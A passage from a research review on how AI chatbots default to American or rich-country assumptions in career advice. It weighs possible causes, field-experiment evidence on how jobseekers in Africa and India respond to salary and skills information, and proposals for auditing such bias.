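The user can tell these apart by asking which country and year the figure is for and who published it, then looking it up. If the figure is American, repeating the question with "in India, in rupees" may fix the problem. If it matches no source, rewording is unlikely to help, and the user needs a published source such as a labour survey. A yearly salary in dollars or a licence issued by an American state also suggests the answer is for the wrong country.

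Users should open the cited source, because a citation alone is weak evidence that a figure is right. In the WorldBench tests, 650 answers mentioned the World Bank, and their average error was still 0.465. Users also may not spot American information on their own. Wang and Suresh measured which country's rules chatbots used, but not whether anyone noticed when the rules didn't apply to them.

The correct answer, $1,740, is still easy to misuse because it is adjusted upwards to account for lower prices in India. Someone who converted it into rupees at the bank's exchange rate and requested that amount in a salary negotiation would be asking for several times the average.

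## Why do models assume a rich-country labour market?

Nobody has traced the bias in career advice to its source. Experiments on related subjects show that unlabelled training text, later training and instructions to give a single answer can each strengthen a default to one country. Missing records and American job lists may contribute too, but this is still an inference. Some of the apparent bias may also arise because models tend to recommend AI careers to everyone, wherever they live.

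### Training text

An LLM first learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it from the web. If most pages about careers describe American jobs, the model is most likely to continue a question about careers with American details. Wang and Suresh suggest this as one reason for the American defaults they found on taxes and labour protections. They point to FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of English web text, and to Llama 3, whose training text was about 8% non-English.

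Those figures describe languages, not countries, and many job advertisements in Lagos and Mumbai are in English. Career pages, job advertisements and forums plausibly come mostly from rich countries, but this is an inference, because no known study counts how much career text comes from each country.

An invented example shows what such an imbalance would do. Someone asks "How do I get my first accounting job?" without saying where they live. Career text and users come from four countries, in these proportions:

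| Country | Share of career text | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 20% | 10% |
| India | 15% | 40% |
| Nigeria | 5% | 30% |

A model that always gives the most likely answer will give the American one, which suits 20 users in every 100. Adding some randomness barely helps. If the model picked countries in proportion to their share of the text, its answers would suit 21 or 22 users in 100: 12 Americans, 2 Britons, 6 Indians and one or two Nigerians.

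Better-balanced training text would only partly solve the problem. If the text matched the users exactly, the most likely answer would be the one for India, which suits 40 in 100 users. No mix of text can make one answer fit four labour markets, so the chatbot can help the other 60 only by finding out where they are. Balance still matters once the chatbot knows the country, because a model trained on little Nigerian text will have little to offer a Nigerian user.

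Models show this kind of default on simple facts. Mor-Lan and colleagues asked them 44 questions, such as what the national emergency number is, without naming a place. In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of answers included the American fact. If the models had favoured no country, 26% would have included it, because the American fact is sometimes also the local one.

Among countries that share a language, the answers tended to favour those with more speakers. South Africa was under-represented in English, Bolivia and Honduras in Spanish, and Haiti and Mali in French. The number of speakers, on a logarithmic scale, explained 41% of the variation. An imbalance in the amount of text about each country would produce this pattern, but the researchers measured population, not text.

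There is firmer evidence of a related problem, that a model can learn a local fact without learning where it applies. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained small models from scratch on English-language news. They put each article's web address, country and continent at the top for some models and left those labels out for others.

The researchers then used 1,700 multiple-choice questions, such as which agency publishes census figures. They asked each question for two countries with different answers, naming the country in the prompt. A pair counted as a success if the model's preference shifted towards the right answer for both countries. Labels in training raised the success rate from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% for models with 3 billion.

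Since only the labels differed, they must have caused the improvement, but it was small. Increasing model size helped far more, and the best model still failed on three-quarters of the pairs. Commercial models are much larger than these, and the experiment did not involve career advice. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot's training may already include some useful information about Zambian employers that is poorly connected to the word "Zambia".

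### Work that leaves no record

Labels can't make up for missing text. When a shopkeeper in Lusaka hires a neighbour's son, there is usually no advertisement, application or online review for an LLM to learn from. Hooley and colleagues found that informal employers typically hire this way, and most workers in low-income countries have informal jobs.

Suppose employers in a town fill 100 jobs a year, 90 by word of mouth and 10 through advertisements. A company that collects every advertisement to train a model will have text about 10 jobs, nearly all of them formal. The next year's advertisements will add 10 more of the same kind. The extra text would improve the model's information about formal jobs, but it might also make its advice more likely to treat answering advertisements as the normal way to find work.

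This cause is an inference. Comparing a chatbot's advice on formal and informal work in the same country would be an easy way to test it, but no known study has done this. Informal work does leave some traces in household surveys, development agencies' reports and messaging groups. But a survey can show how many people sell vegetables in a market without explaining how a newcomer gets a stall, and the messaging groups are mostly private.

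Live web search has the same limit, because it can find only what someone has published. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on questions that real users had asked chatbots, including one about common mistakes in job interviews. A default American perspective was among the four most frequent failings, and web search didn't consistently improve the answers. The finding on web search covers reliability, fairness and safety together, so it doesn't show how search affects the American default in particular.

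### Job lists from the United States and Europe

Occupational taxonomies are a more formal source of career information. O*NET, from the US Department of Labor, describes what workers do in each American occupation, with scores that experts assign after interviews with workers. ESCO, from the European Commission, lists occupations and skills in many languages to help match people with vacancies across European borders. Its upper levels come from ISCO, the ILO's international classification, but its more detailed levels are European.

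Researchers often apply O*NET's American job scores to other countries, assuming that jobs with the same title involve the same tasks. Lo Bello, Sanchez Puerta and Winkler (2019) tested this assumption in *From Ghana to America*, using surveys from 11 countries, including Ghana, Bolivia, the Philippines and Vietnam. The surveys asked workers about their jobs, including the length of the documents they read, whether they drove, and how repetitive the work was. The researchers turned the answers into scores for five types of task and compared them with O*NET's.

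The two sources matched on three of the five types. The table shows how the amount of each type changes as countries get richer.

| Type of task | Using O*NET scores | Using the workers' surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and creative thinking | Rises | Rises |
| Managing and dealing with people | Rises | Rises |
| Repetitive physical work | Falls | Falls |
| Repetitive mental work | Rises | Falls |
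| Varied physical work, such as driving and repairs | Falls | Rises |

The sources also disagree about how work has changed over time. Varied physical work became more common in seven of the 11 countries according to the surveys, but in only three according to O*NET. For a jobseeker, the disagreement matters most in manual and clerical work. A chatbot that uses American job descriptions might be roughly right about what a manager does in Accra but wrong about what a clerk does there.

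But Lo Bello and colleagues can't show that for individual jobs. Their samples were too small to go below the broadest level of ISCO, which puts all professionals in one group and all clerical workers in another. They surveyed only urban areas, which leaves out most farming. They also had to use judgement to match survey questions to O*NET's scores, so part of the disagreement may come from the questions rather than the jobs.

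Lo Bello and colleagues knew of only three earlier studies that used task data from developing countries instead of American data, including *The Skill Content of Occupations across Low and Middle Income Countries* (Dicarlo, Lo Bello and colleagues, 2016). It is even less clear how well ESCO fits poorer countries, because the 2019 comparison covered only the American scores. At least one project has since adapted a taxonomy to include informal work.

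The link between these lists and chatbots is an inference too. A career tool that matches users to O*NET or ESCO occupations depends directly on the lists. A general chatbot probably learns from them through the many websites that copy their job descriptions.

The lists also affect what developers notice about their users. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) describe several studies that used O*NET to classify what people do with chatbots. They argue that low-income economies need different categories because household production and other kinds of labour are more common there. A developer who sorts conversations into American occupations could easily miss a market trader asking about credit.

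### Later training

After instruction tuning, developers usually train a model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. If those people are mostly American, advice suited to the United States may seem normal to them.

A rater who doesn't know where the user lives also has no reason to mark down an answer meant for Americans. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) found that giving evaluators some background about the user could reverse the ranking of two models and led them to rely less on surface features such as style. Raters without that background may therefore reward a polished answer about the wrong country, though nobody has tested this with career advice.

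Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models before and after instruction tuning. In every model family, the tuned versions more often gave the answer that applies to the United States. They also listed more answers per question, and the two increases were closely correlated (0.95). When asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, one model gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan.

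In the scoring, that reply counted as including the American answer, even though it also gave the Korean one. Across the models, 17.5% of responses added the American fact to a correct local one, while 6.5% replaced the local fact with it. Later training therefore seems to make models add the United States as a standard example more than it makes them leave out other countries. In career advice, an extra paragraph about American licences would be a nuisance, but less harmful than advice that covered only American licences.

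Some researchers think national bias comes mainly from tuning, the later stage of training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven raw models and their tuned versions to judge which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in a dispute. Most raw models were close to neutral, but after tuning, six of the seven shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the odds of favouring China rose from about even to 18 to 1.

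Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the raw models may have had preferences their test didn't bring out. Their finding also doesn't carry over easily to practical advice. In Wang and Suresh's audit, when the models had to give one answer to an English prompt, the Chinese models used American rules 81% of the time and the American models 70%. If developers passed on their own country's assumptions, the Chinese models should have used American rules less often than the American ones.

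The effects of training text and later training may also compound. In controlled experiments, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that later training amplified imbalances of opinion already present in the text. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) found that asking models to "recommend" a brand instead of "name" one moved them towards a particular choice even before later training, and that this shift grew after preference training in all three sets of models.

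The same brand study also complicates the explanation based on American raters, because no rater judged half of the preference pairs for OLMo 3, an open model. The developers instead paired an answer from a version of Qwen with one from a much smaller model. Assumptions about work could pass from one model to another this way without anyone choosing them.

### One answer, in English

Product design has the clearest experimental support of any cause, because researchers can change a finished model's instructions and keep everything else the same. Wang and Suresh did this with short English prompts such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". Without extra instructions, about 24% of answers used only American rules, and most of the others compared several countries or stayed general. Telling the models to be helpful and concise made almost no difference, but telling them to give their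 "single best response" produced the 74.5% reported earlier.

A chatbot that favours short, decisive replies may give a firmly American answer even when its underlying bias is mild. It could avoid this by asking for the user's country, but models often don't. In *LUCid* (2026), a test of personalised answers, most replies to location-sensitive questions assumed a Western setting when the models had no information about the user.

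The language of the prompt adds to the problem. When Wang and Suresh asked in Chinese, models that answered for a single country mostly used Chinese rules. Many people in poorer countries write to chatbots in English even if it isn't their first language. Daepp and Slaughter analysed 686,722 conversations from 2024 with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that English was strongly over-represented in Asia and Africa, especially where models handled the local languages badly.

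Weak support for a language can lead indirectly to American advice. A Tanzanian who gets clumsy answers in Swahili may switch to English and then get advice based on American rules. The evidence for these two steps comes from different studies, and nobody has followed the same users through both. Switching back to the local language wouldn't fully solve the problem, since Mor-Lan and colleagues found the American default in other languages too.

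### Do models recommend AI careers to everyone?

Alternatively, models may push AI and technology careers on everyone, including Americans. The advice would then suit Zambia worse than California because Zambia has fewer such jobs, not because the model assumed the user was American.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for five recommendations at a time. The 25 career prompts asked for the best industries, job roles, career paths, professions and types of job. AI appeared in 61% of the career lists, and its average position in those lists was 1.7 out of five. It appeared in nearly 99% of the lists of what to study.

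Trabelsi and colleagues describe this result as prominence rather than bias because there is no agreed figure for how often AI should appear. The wording of the prompts probably also raised AI's prominence. Every prompt asked for the "top", "best" or "most promising" current options, and the researchers cite other work in which such wording made models recommend AI more often. Someone who asks for a steady job near home might get a different list.

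The salary test compared the models' estimates with official wage records from applications for the H-1B, an American visa for skilled foreign workers. It matched AI jobs with similar non-AI jobs in the same occupation, industry and state. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the non-AI jobs. Changing only the job title to the AI version raised the estimate by about 10%, while the real difference in pay between the matched jobs was under 3%.

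A Kenyan accountant comparing careers could therefore get an inflated salary estimate for machine learning, even if the model used the right country. But the study used only American salaries, and its career prompts didn't name a country, so it doesn't show whether the bias towards AI it found differs for users in poorer countries.

This explanation could account for some of the near-uniform skill lists in the African audit, but not for advice based on American employment rules or a model that recommends Edinburgh to every student. The tilts toward rich countries and toward AI careers may also share a cause. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that public enthusiasm for AI in the training text contributes to the preference for AI careers. If much of that enthusiasm comes from rich countries, the preference is partly a rich-country default as well.

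### How to separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different result if researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced training text | Train identical small models on career text that is 60% or 20% American | The American default shrinks along with the American share |
| Missing records | Add Kenyan job advertisements to the training text | Advice on formal jobs in Kenya improves, but advice on informal work doesn't |
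| Job lists | Run one career tool with O*NET and then with a locally surveyed list | The suggested jobs and skills change |
| Later training | Ask the same career questions at each saved stage of one model | The American default grows from stage to stage |
| Product design | Tell one finished model to ask for the user's country before answering | The American default mostly disappears |
| Preference for AI careers | Ask about careers in Canada and Zambia, and compare the answers with vacancies in each | The model over-recommends AI by a similar factor in both countries |

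The last test needs vacancy figures because equal numbers of recommendations could be misleading without them. Suppose AI jobs make up 5% of graduate vacancies in Canada and 1% in Zambia. A model that only exaggerates AI might recommend it at four times its share of vacancies, in 20% of suggestions for Canada and 4% for Zambia. A model that recommends AI in 20% of suggestions for both countries is exaggerating AI and also failing to adjust for the country.

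The product test is the easiest, since anyone with access to a chatbot could run it in a day. A university could also run the test of later training, because OLMo 3 is available at several stages of its training. Changing the training text takes more resources, but Mukherjee and colleagues have shown that it can work with small models.

Experiments that change one thing at a time could miss causes that work together. If preference training amplifies an existing imbalance in the career text, it may look harmless in a model trained on balanced text and harmful in one trained on imbalanced text. To detect this, researchers would need to train four versions of the same model, on balanced and imbalanced career text, each with and without preference training.

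## What happens to people who follow advice made for another labour market?

Nobody knows how much harm such advice does, because no known study has traced a person's unemployment or low pay to AI advice suited to another country. The closest evidence comes from field experiments in Africa and India, in which researchers changed what jobseekers believed about their skills, pay or chances of finding work. In South Africa, accurate information about skills raised earnings by about a quarter. In India, the prospect of jobs from an online platform made graduates less likely to be working a year later. Neither experiment used a chatbot, so the case for harm depends on whether chatbot advice changes people's beliefs in similar ways.

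### Who is exposed to the advice

Early users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in poorer countries were more likely to use it mainly for study or work, and less likely to use it mainly for leisure. Daepp and Slaughter drew their sample from 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories, taking up to 250 users per country who each had at least five conversations between April and September 2024. A language model sorted the conversations by purpose.

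In two-thirds of countries, most users mainly used the chatbot for schoolwork. The share who did so tended to be larger in countries with lower income per person (correlation −0.64). These countries also tended to have a larger share of users who mainly used it for work (−0.38) and a smaller share who mainly used it for leisure (0.69).

These figures don't measure how many people ask for career advice, because the work category combines paid work, job search and projects that might help someone get hired, such as a personal website. It would include both a Zambian accountant who wants a spreadsheet formula and a Zambian graduate who wants to know which jobs to aim for.

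The pattern may also reflect who had started using chatbots by 2024 more than what people in poorer countries need. Daepp and Slaughter suggest that students may adopt chatbots first, and that workers in rich countries may have been paying for other products.

They also cite newer research on the spread of AI use. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT use has since grown dramatically in lower- and middle-income countries. Microsoft, however, found that adoption in late 2025 was growing twice as fast in the richer Global North as in the Global South. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that people in lower-income regions were more likely to see AI as a tool for learning and entrepreneurship, both of which can easily include career questions.

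### Where people look for work

Information can change which jobs people look for without making them search harder. *Jobseekers’ Beliefs about Comparative Advantage and (Mis)Directed Search* (Kiss, Garlick and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with young people from disadvantaged backgrounds in Johannesburg, most of whom wanted entry-level jobs. At day-long workshops, the researchers tested participants on skills such as communication and numeracy, and asked them which skill they ranked higher in compared with similar jobseekers. Participants' answers were only slightly more accurate than random guesses.

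At half of the workshops, chosen at random, the researchers gave participants their results. In the smaller experiment, with 278 people, those who learned their results were more likely to apply for jobs that needed their stronger skill. Someone who had wrongly thought she was better with words than with numbers might apply to be a cashier instead of a call-centre agent. People who had misjudged their strengths targeted their search less well than those who hadn't, and learning their results closed about 80% of that gap.

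The larger experiment followed 4,389 people for about three and a half months. Those who learned their results had weekly earnings and hourly wages roughly 25% higher than the comparison group. In an earlier version of the same paper, Kiss, Garlick and colleagues (2023) also found that people who learned their results were more likely to have formal jobs. There was at most weak evidence that more of them were working, so the gain came mainly from better jobs.

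A chatbot usually can't test how a user's skills compare with those of other local jobseekers, but it may still tell the user which strengths to build a job search around, based on what employers in another country want. If that advice leaves a user's mistaken view of their strengths uncorrected, they miss out on a gain like the one in Johannesburg. Advice that creates a new mistake may leave them worse off than no advice. The experiments measured only the gains from correcting mistakes, so they don't show that a new one would cost someone a quarter of their earnings.

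### What people expect to earn

Many young jobseekers in poor countries already expect more pay than they will get, even without AI advice based on American salaries. *Updating great expectations* (Jones and Santos, 2020) followed about 2,100 final-year students from six large Mozambican universities into the labour market. The middle half of them expected to earn between 21,000 and 38,750 meticais a month (about $300 to $550) after a year of work. During the 18-month follow-up, the typical graduate who found paid work never earned more than about half of what they had expected, after adjusting for inflation.

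Part of that gap may reflect timing, since many graduates had not yet worked for a full year. In Uganda, *Meet Your Future* (Alfonsi, Namubiru and Spaziani, 2025) found that 94% of the vocational students in its comparison group overestimated what their first job would pay. Only 50% had expected that job to pay more than they were earning a year later.

*Misinformed, mismatched, or misled?* (Jones, Santos and Xirinda, 2020) attributes over a third of the Mozambican graduates' errors to people ending up in jobs that didn't match their plans or training, and the rest to misleading reference points, such as the salaries of a few very well-paid people. A software developer's salary in California could easily become another such reference point.

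A single figure might not change expectations much, however. Jones and Santos sent some of the graduates a text message every quarter with the average pay of other recent graduates. One example put it at 14,000 meticais a month. Their basic model of how people respond is:

New expectation = old expectation + β × (figure in the message − old expectation)

Here β is the weight a person gives to the message, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who believes it completely. The researchers estimated it at about 0.07 in the short term and 0.16 in the long term, so a figure 10% below what a graduate expected lowered the expectation by about 0.7% at first and 1.6% eventually. Even real job offers had a weight of only 0.22. By the end of the experiment, the messages had lowered expectations by about 13% compared with the group that got none.

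If people treat a chatbot's figures the same way, a single salary figure would have little effect, whether inflated or accurate. But *Can information correct optimistic wage expectations?*, the published article from the same experiment, reports strong evidence that graduates responded only weakly to bad news. People might therefore accept an inflated figure more readily than a later correction.

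A chatbot's answer could also influence people more than a text message because it seems personal. In Mozambique, messages about graduates of the recipient's own university or field tended to lower expectations more than a message about all graduates. Nobody has run the same test with chatbot answers.

### How long people hold out

People with high expectations lose income when they turn down jobs while waiting for better ones. A person's reservation wage is the lowest pay they would accept. *How do Digital Platforms affect Employment and Job Search?* (Kelley, Ksoll and Magruder, 2023) shows what can happen when it rises without good reason.

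The researchers worked with 2,662 recent graduates of Indian vocational courses in trades such as logistics, sales and security. They registered a randomly chosen group with Job Shikari, a platform that texted job openings, and told the graduates they had been registered. Members of this group received fewer than two job messages each on average. A second group had priority on the platform and received about 17 more. The comparison group stayed off the platform.

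After 12 months, people in the ordinary group were nine percentage points less likely to be working than the comparison group. Their reservation wages had risen, and the good offers they were waiting for hadn't come. In the priority group, the employment gap was only four points, and reservation wages had fallen. Some of them had apparently learned what to expect by seeing many real vacancies.

If chatbots have a similar effect, vague encouragement would be riskier than specific information. "Recruiters are actively searching LinkedIn for people with your skills" raises hopes that the user can't check, while a list of twenty current vacancies with their pay would show the user what jobs are available. But jobseekers may reasonably take registration with a real job platform more seriously than a chatbot's encouragement, so advice alone could have a much smaller effect.

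Some patience is sensible, as an invented example shows. A graduate in India gets one job offer a month. Of these, 60% pay 10,000 rupees a month, 30% pay 12,000 and 10% pay 15,000. She keeps the first job she accepts until two years have passed.

| Lowest pay she accepts | Average wait | Average earnings over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rupees | 1 month | 255,000 rupees |
| 12,000 rupees | 2.5 months | 274,000 rupees |
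| 15,000 rupees | 10 months | 222,000 rupees |

Her best choice is to take the first offer of at least 12,000 rupees. Suppose a chatbot persuades her that 40% of offers pay 15,000 rupees and 30% pay each of the lower amounts. Waiting for 15,000 would then look like the best plan, with expected earnings of 322,500 rupees. If she stuck to it, she would actually earn 222,000 on average, 52,000 less than if she took the first offer of at least 12,000. In practice, she would probably notice after a few months that offers of 15,000 are rare, as some of the priority group seem to have done.

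Accurate pay information might also shorten the wait for a job, but the evidence is weaker. Santos, Jones and Xirinda (2024), in *Entrada informada no mercado de trabalho*, used the Mozambican text-message experiment to study how quickly graduates found work. Those who got messages about their own field took jobs at a 26% higher monthly rate than the comparison group, but the difference is significant only at the lenient 10% level. For all the messages together, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance.

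One result goes against the idea that higher pay figures make people wait for better-paid jobs. Among graduates who got the general message, each extra 1,000 meticais in the reported average pay was associated with a 43% higher rate of taking a job. But the reported average rose in most rounds, so the higher rate could equally come from receiving more messages.

### What people spend and what they overlook

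Suppose a graduate in Maputo follows a chatbot's advice, studies for two months and takes a cloud-computing exam that costs $100. The fee is half a month's pay at the average of 14,000 meticais (about $200) in the example message. If she could have been working during those two months, she would also lose about $400 in wages, four times the fee.

A graduate who spends two months studying often couldn't have been working during that time anyway. Only about 10% of the Mozambican graduates had found a job after three months, and it took about a year for half of them to find one. Someone who would otherwise be waiting for work loses little by studying, provided she keeps applying.

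Whether employers value the certificate matters more. Kiss and colleagues report from a companion study that information about skills had larger effects on employment and earnings when both jobseekers and employers saw it. Kreft (2025), in *Information, skills and job search*, compared estimates from different settings and concluded that such information helps most when people had no credible way to show employers their skills. A certificate could give them one, but only if the employer in Maputo recognises it.

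Advice that fits another place can also lead people to apply for jobs in the wrong place. Most of Job Shikari's vacancies were in Delhi, far from many of the people who received them. In the south-west and east of India, graduates in the priority group seem to have realised from a steady stream of messages with job locations that the platform was offering jobs they wouldn't move for, and then accepted other work sooner. A user whose chatbot recommends international job boards may send many unanswered applications before learning the same thing.

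Job platforms that are more local don't automatically help either. *The gendered impact of digital jobs platforms* found that encouraging Mozambican technical-college graduates to use platforms for formal jobs and informal tasks had no significant overall effect on employment. Men benefited moderately on average, but women didn't. In *Informing the Job Search*, Afridi, Sahoo and Sangwan (2026) gave people in Delhi help with a job-matching platform and sent them labour-market information by phone. The experiment included more than 3,000 people, and employment had not changed overall after a year.

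People who follow advice made for another labour market can miss local options they never think to consider, and this harm is the hardest to see. In *Reaching marginalised jobseekers through public employment services*, Witte, Roth and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to make such options visible in Addis Ababa. Each week, a contractor compiled about 600 local vacancies from job boards, newspapers and websites into a booklet. The researchers randomly chose 57 of the city's 113 public employment offices to receive it.

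The booklets helped women with less than 12 years of education. In districts with booklets, 42.5% of these women had paid work, compared with 37.1% elsewhere, and their average income was 22% higher. Other jobseekers saw no measurable benefit. The results are preliminary.

Hardly anyone applied for a job from the booklets, and almost none of these women did. They still found work mainly through friends and family. Witte and colleagues think that neighbours passed the information on, and that it led the women to search more and aim higher. The women's expected wages rose by 17% and they found more work, whereas in India higher hopes had gone with less work. One plausible reason for the difference is that the booklets raised expectations by listing actual jobs nearby.

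Local knowledge can also be wrong or incomplete. Mozambican students tend to overestimate what a degree will earn them in the public sector, and few plan to work for themselves, according to IGC's *Subjective expectations, labour market choices, and migration among university students in Mozambique*. A chatbot that suggested private firms or self-employment would widen these students' choices, even if it had learned about both from American examples.

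### When ambitious advice pays

Jones and colleagues found no evidence that the more optimistic Mozambican graduates did worse in the labour market. The study was observational, so optimistic graduates may also have had advantages that hid any harm from their optimism. But the finding directly challenges the claim that inflated expectations lead to unemployment.

The strongest evidence that optimism can help comes from a six-year experiment in Uganda, reported in *The Search for Good Jobs*. Bandiera, Bassi and colleagues (2023) offered some disadvantaged young people six months of training in trades such as welding, plumbing and hairdressing. They also offered to pass some trainees' details to local firms that might interview them.

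The trainees were very hopeful at graduation. The median trainee put the chance of a job offer from a firm in one of these trades within a month at 30%. But only 16% of those in the extra service got a call back from a firm. They took this as a judgment of themselves, although the firms' decisions had little to do with the individual applicant. They searched less and aimed at worse firms.

Years later, trainees who received the extra service were still behind those who received only the training. Their benefit from training was less than half as large on an index that combined earnings, employment and job quality. The trainees who kept their unrealistic hopes had searched harder, aimed at better firms and found better jobs.

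These trainees had new skills to offer, and their optimism made them search more. In the Indian experiment, the platform gave people a reason to wait but did not improve their skills. Chatbot advice to "aim higher" could have either effect, depending on whether the user has skills to offer and keeps applying.

The Ugandan result also suggests that making chatbots more realistic carries a risk. A blunt statement that few people in Kampala get formal jobs might be accurate and still lead a qualified electrician to give up. Bandiera and colleagues think general information about the market is less risky than news that people take personally. They point to job fairs in Ethiopia, where optimistic jobseekers lowered their expectations without becoming discouraged.

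In an experiment with 1,111 students, Alfonsi and colleagues paired Ugandan vocational students with successful graduates of similar courses. The mentors offered realistic encouragement, explaining that first jobs often pay little or nothing but can lead to better ones. Students had tended to assume that starting in unpaid work would be no better for them in the long run than starting out unemployed.

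The mentored students' reservation wages fell by 32%, and they were 25% less likely to turn down an offer while looking for their first job. After a year, they earned 18% more than the comparison group. Job referrals and search tips don't explain the gain. The students whose mentors mainly encouraged them to persevere did best.

A chatbot could repeat the mentors' message, but whether it is true depends on the place. Unpaid work in a Kampala garage may lead to a paid job, but in another city or trade it may not. The mentors knew the message was true where they lived because they had recently taken the same route.

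Some of the advice that looks most imported, such as "use LinkedIn", may work well when jobseekers are shown how to follow it. Kelley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wheeler and colleagues (2022) in which training South African jobseekers to open LinkedIn accounts and apply for jobs raised employment by seven percentage points. Kelley and colleagues suggest that LinkedIn may have had better jobs than Job Shikari, or that the training may have given people realistic expectations.

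Learning English is another standard tip that might be right. Mozambican graduates who rated themselves fluent found jobs at more than twice the monthly rate of those with the least English, after Santos and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. Graduates who had done an internship found jobs at a 67% higher rate than those who hadn't. English and internships may not have caused these differences, since graduates with either may also have had better-connected families.

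### Is imported advice better than none?

For someone with no counsellor, a chatbot should be compared with whatever help they would otherwise get. On current evidence, human career guidance doesn't seem very effective. The European Commission's *Youth Employment in Sub-Saharan Africa Toolkit* (2025) rates the effects of career guidance on employment and earnings as low. It also rates the strength of the evidence as low, and finds too little evidence to judge the cost.

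White's *Careers advice or guidance*, the technical report behind these ratings, estimates the average effect on employment at 0.04 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If half of a group would have found work without advice, this effect would raise the share to 51.8%, or one extra job for every 55 people advised.

The average comes from only three studies. The toolkit's summary describes all three as randomised trials, but White's report shows that only two were, one of job fairs in Ethiopia and one of a job-search workshop in South Africa. The third study compared 47 students on a special university programme in Rwanda with 100 other students. It found much larger effects than the two trials, probably in part because its two groups differed to begin with.

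None of these studies tested career counselling as most people understand it, in which an adviser gets to know someone over months. The South African workshop lasted 90 minutes. The review also leaves out the Ugandan mentoring experiment, which was closer to this kind of counselling and had much better results. The low rating therefore reflects how little short events have done on average, and good local advice could still help.

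A small average effect can also hide larger benefits for some people. Six months after the Ethiopian job fairs, 12% of the least educated jobseekers who attended had permanent jobs, compared with 6% of similar people who didn't. More educated jobseekers saw no such gain. People with the least access to advice may benefit most from it, as in the experiment with vacancy booklets in Addis Ababa.

Some useful help requires no local knowledge. The South African workshop made no difference on its own, but a version in which participants also wrote a job-search plan raised applications by 18%, responses from employers by 30% and employment by 26%. Without any information about Durban, a chatbot could help someone there plan how many applications to send this week, on which days to send them, and whom to ask for a recommendation. It would need much more information to suggest which jobs to apply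 for.

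## How should the bias be measured?

To measure the bias, researchers need to vary the user's place of work and nationality separately, include rich countries for comparison, and have the answers rated by people who know each labour market. No known audit of career advice does all of this. The choice of statistics also matters, because one common method gives the same score to a model that matches a poor country's jobs exactly and to a model that ignores them.

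### What the main benchmark leaves out

CareerNet, an American benchmark for AI career advice, doesn't measure whether an answer fits the place where the user lives. It draws on CareerVillage, a website where people ask and answer career questions. The Learning Agency's *CareerNet Technical Overview* (2025) describes a plan for 6,000 questions, half on general careers and retraining and half on computing and health jobs. Human raters score the website's answers on four-point scales for correctness, completeness and coherence.

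Renaissance Philanthropy's *Can AI Give Reliable Career Advice?* reports three models' results on 300 of these questions. About 77% of the answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the top mark, "fully complete", while Llama 4 Maverick ranked first for coherence. In Renaissance Philanthropy's later update, *Expanding the CareerNet Benchmark*, Claude Fable earned the top mark for completeness on 84% of its answers. An automated scoring model gave these marks.

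Renaissance Philanthropy compares the first results to a C grade at school. If that grade is based on the 77% of answers that got the top mark, it is too harsh, because the share of top marks isn't the average mark. If every other answer fell one step short on a four-point scale, the average would be 94% of the maximum.

A bigger problem is that the test of models measures only completeness and coherence. The first report calls coherence "correctness", but defines it as being well written and easy to follow. If someone in Lusaka asked how to become a nurse, an answer giving the steps for an American licence could earn full marks on both measures.

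The human raters might not have noticed such a mistake either. According to JobLeads' *Career Advising Data Annotator*, a copy of the recruitment notice, they had to be authorised to work in the United States. CareerNet's makers recognise that place matters, noting in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Building Public AI Infrastructure* that pay and openings for nurses differ between Topeka, Kansas, and New York City. They added tags so that developers can update the data for particular areas, and call for better ways to test whether advice fits the person. For now, CareerNet is useful for comparing the general quality of models, but a high score is not evidence that a model gives good advice in Zambia.

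### An audit that separates the four failures

Suppose a user writes: "I have a diploma in accounting and two years' experience as a shop's bookkeeper. Which jobs should I apply for, and how?" The audit would send this question with four different endings.

| Ending | What it tests | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rich-country default | The model uses American job titles, pay or rules without asking where the user is |
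| "I live in Zambia and want to work here." | Insensitivity to country, local factual error | The advice matches the advice for Canada, or gets Zambian facts wrong |
| "I am Zambian." | How the model handles an unclear place of work | The model picks a country without saying so |
| "I am Zambian. I live in Canada and want to work here." | Nationality stereotyping | The jobs pay less than those for a Canadian with the same record |

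The audit needs to run the same prompts for rich countries, which the African audit did not do. Canada and Germany are obvious choices, but including a small rich country, such as Estonia, and a large poorer one, such as India, would also help. If models give Indians good advice and Estonians bad advice, the bias probably depends more on how much text there is about a country than on its income.

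An easy first step would be to repeat the African audit with Canada and Germany added. *Codebook and Annotated Dataset for LLM Career Guidance Analysis* (2026) contains the audit's 60 answers and coding rules, so its count of local references, which has no benchmark yet, could be compared with counts for those two countries.

Models can also give too much weight to a location. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on creative-writing prompts and open-ended questions in which the user's location was irrelevant. It compared prompts naming each of 193 countries with prompts that gave no location or listed it as "Unknown". Some answers still referred to the named country. A career audit could test for this with a question such as how to calculate a profit margin, since the method is the same in Lusaka and Toronto.

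Prompts that do not name a country must not reveal it indirectly. Mentioning rupees or M-Pesa would do so, and even the choice between "CV" and "résumé" might. Wang and Suresh removed the names of countries, laws and agencies from their prompts.

### Repeats, languages and follow-up questions

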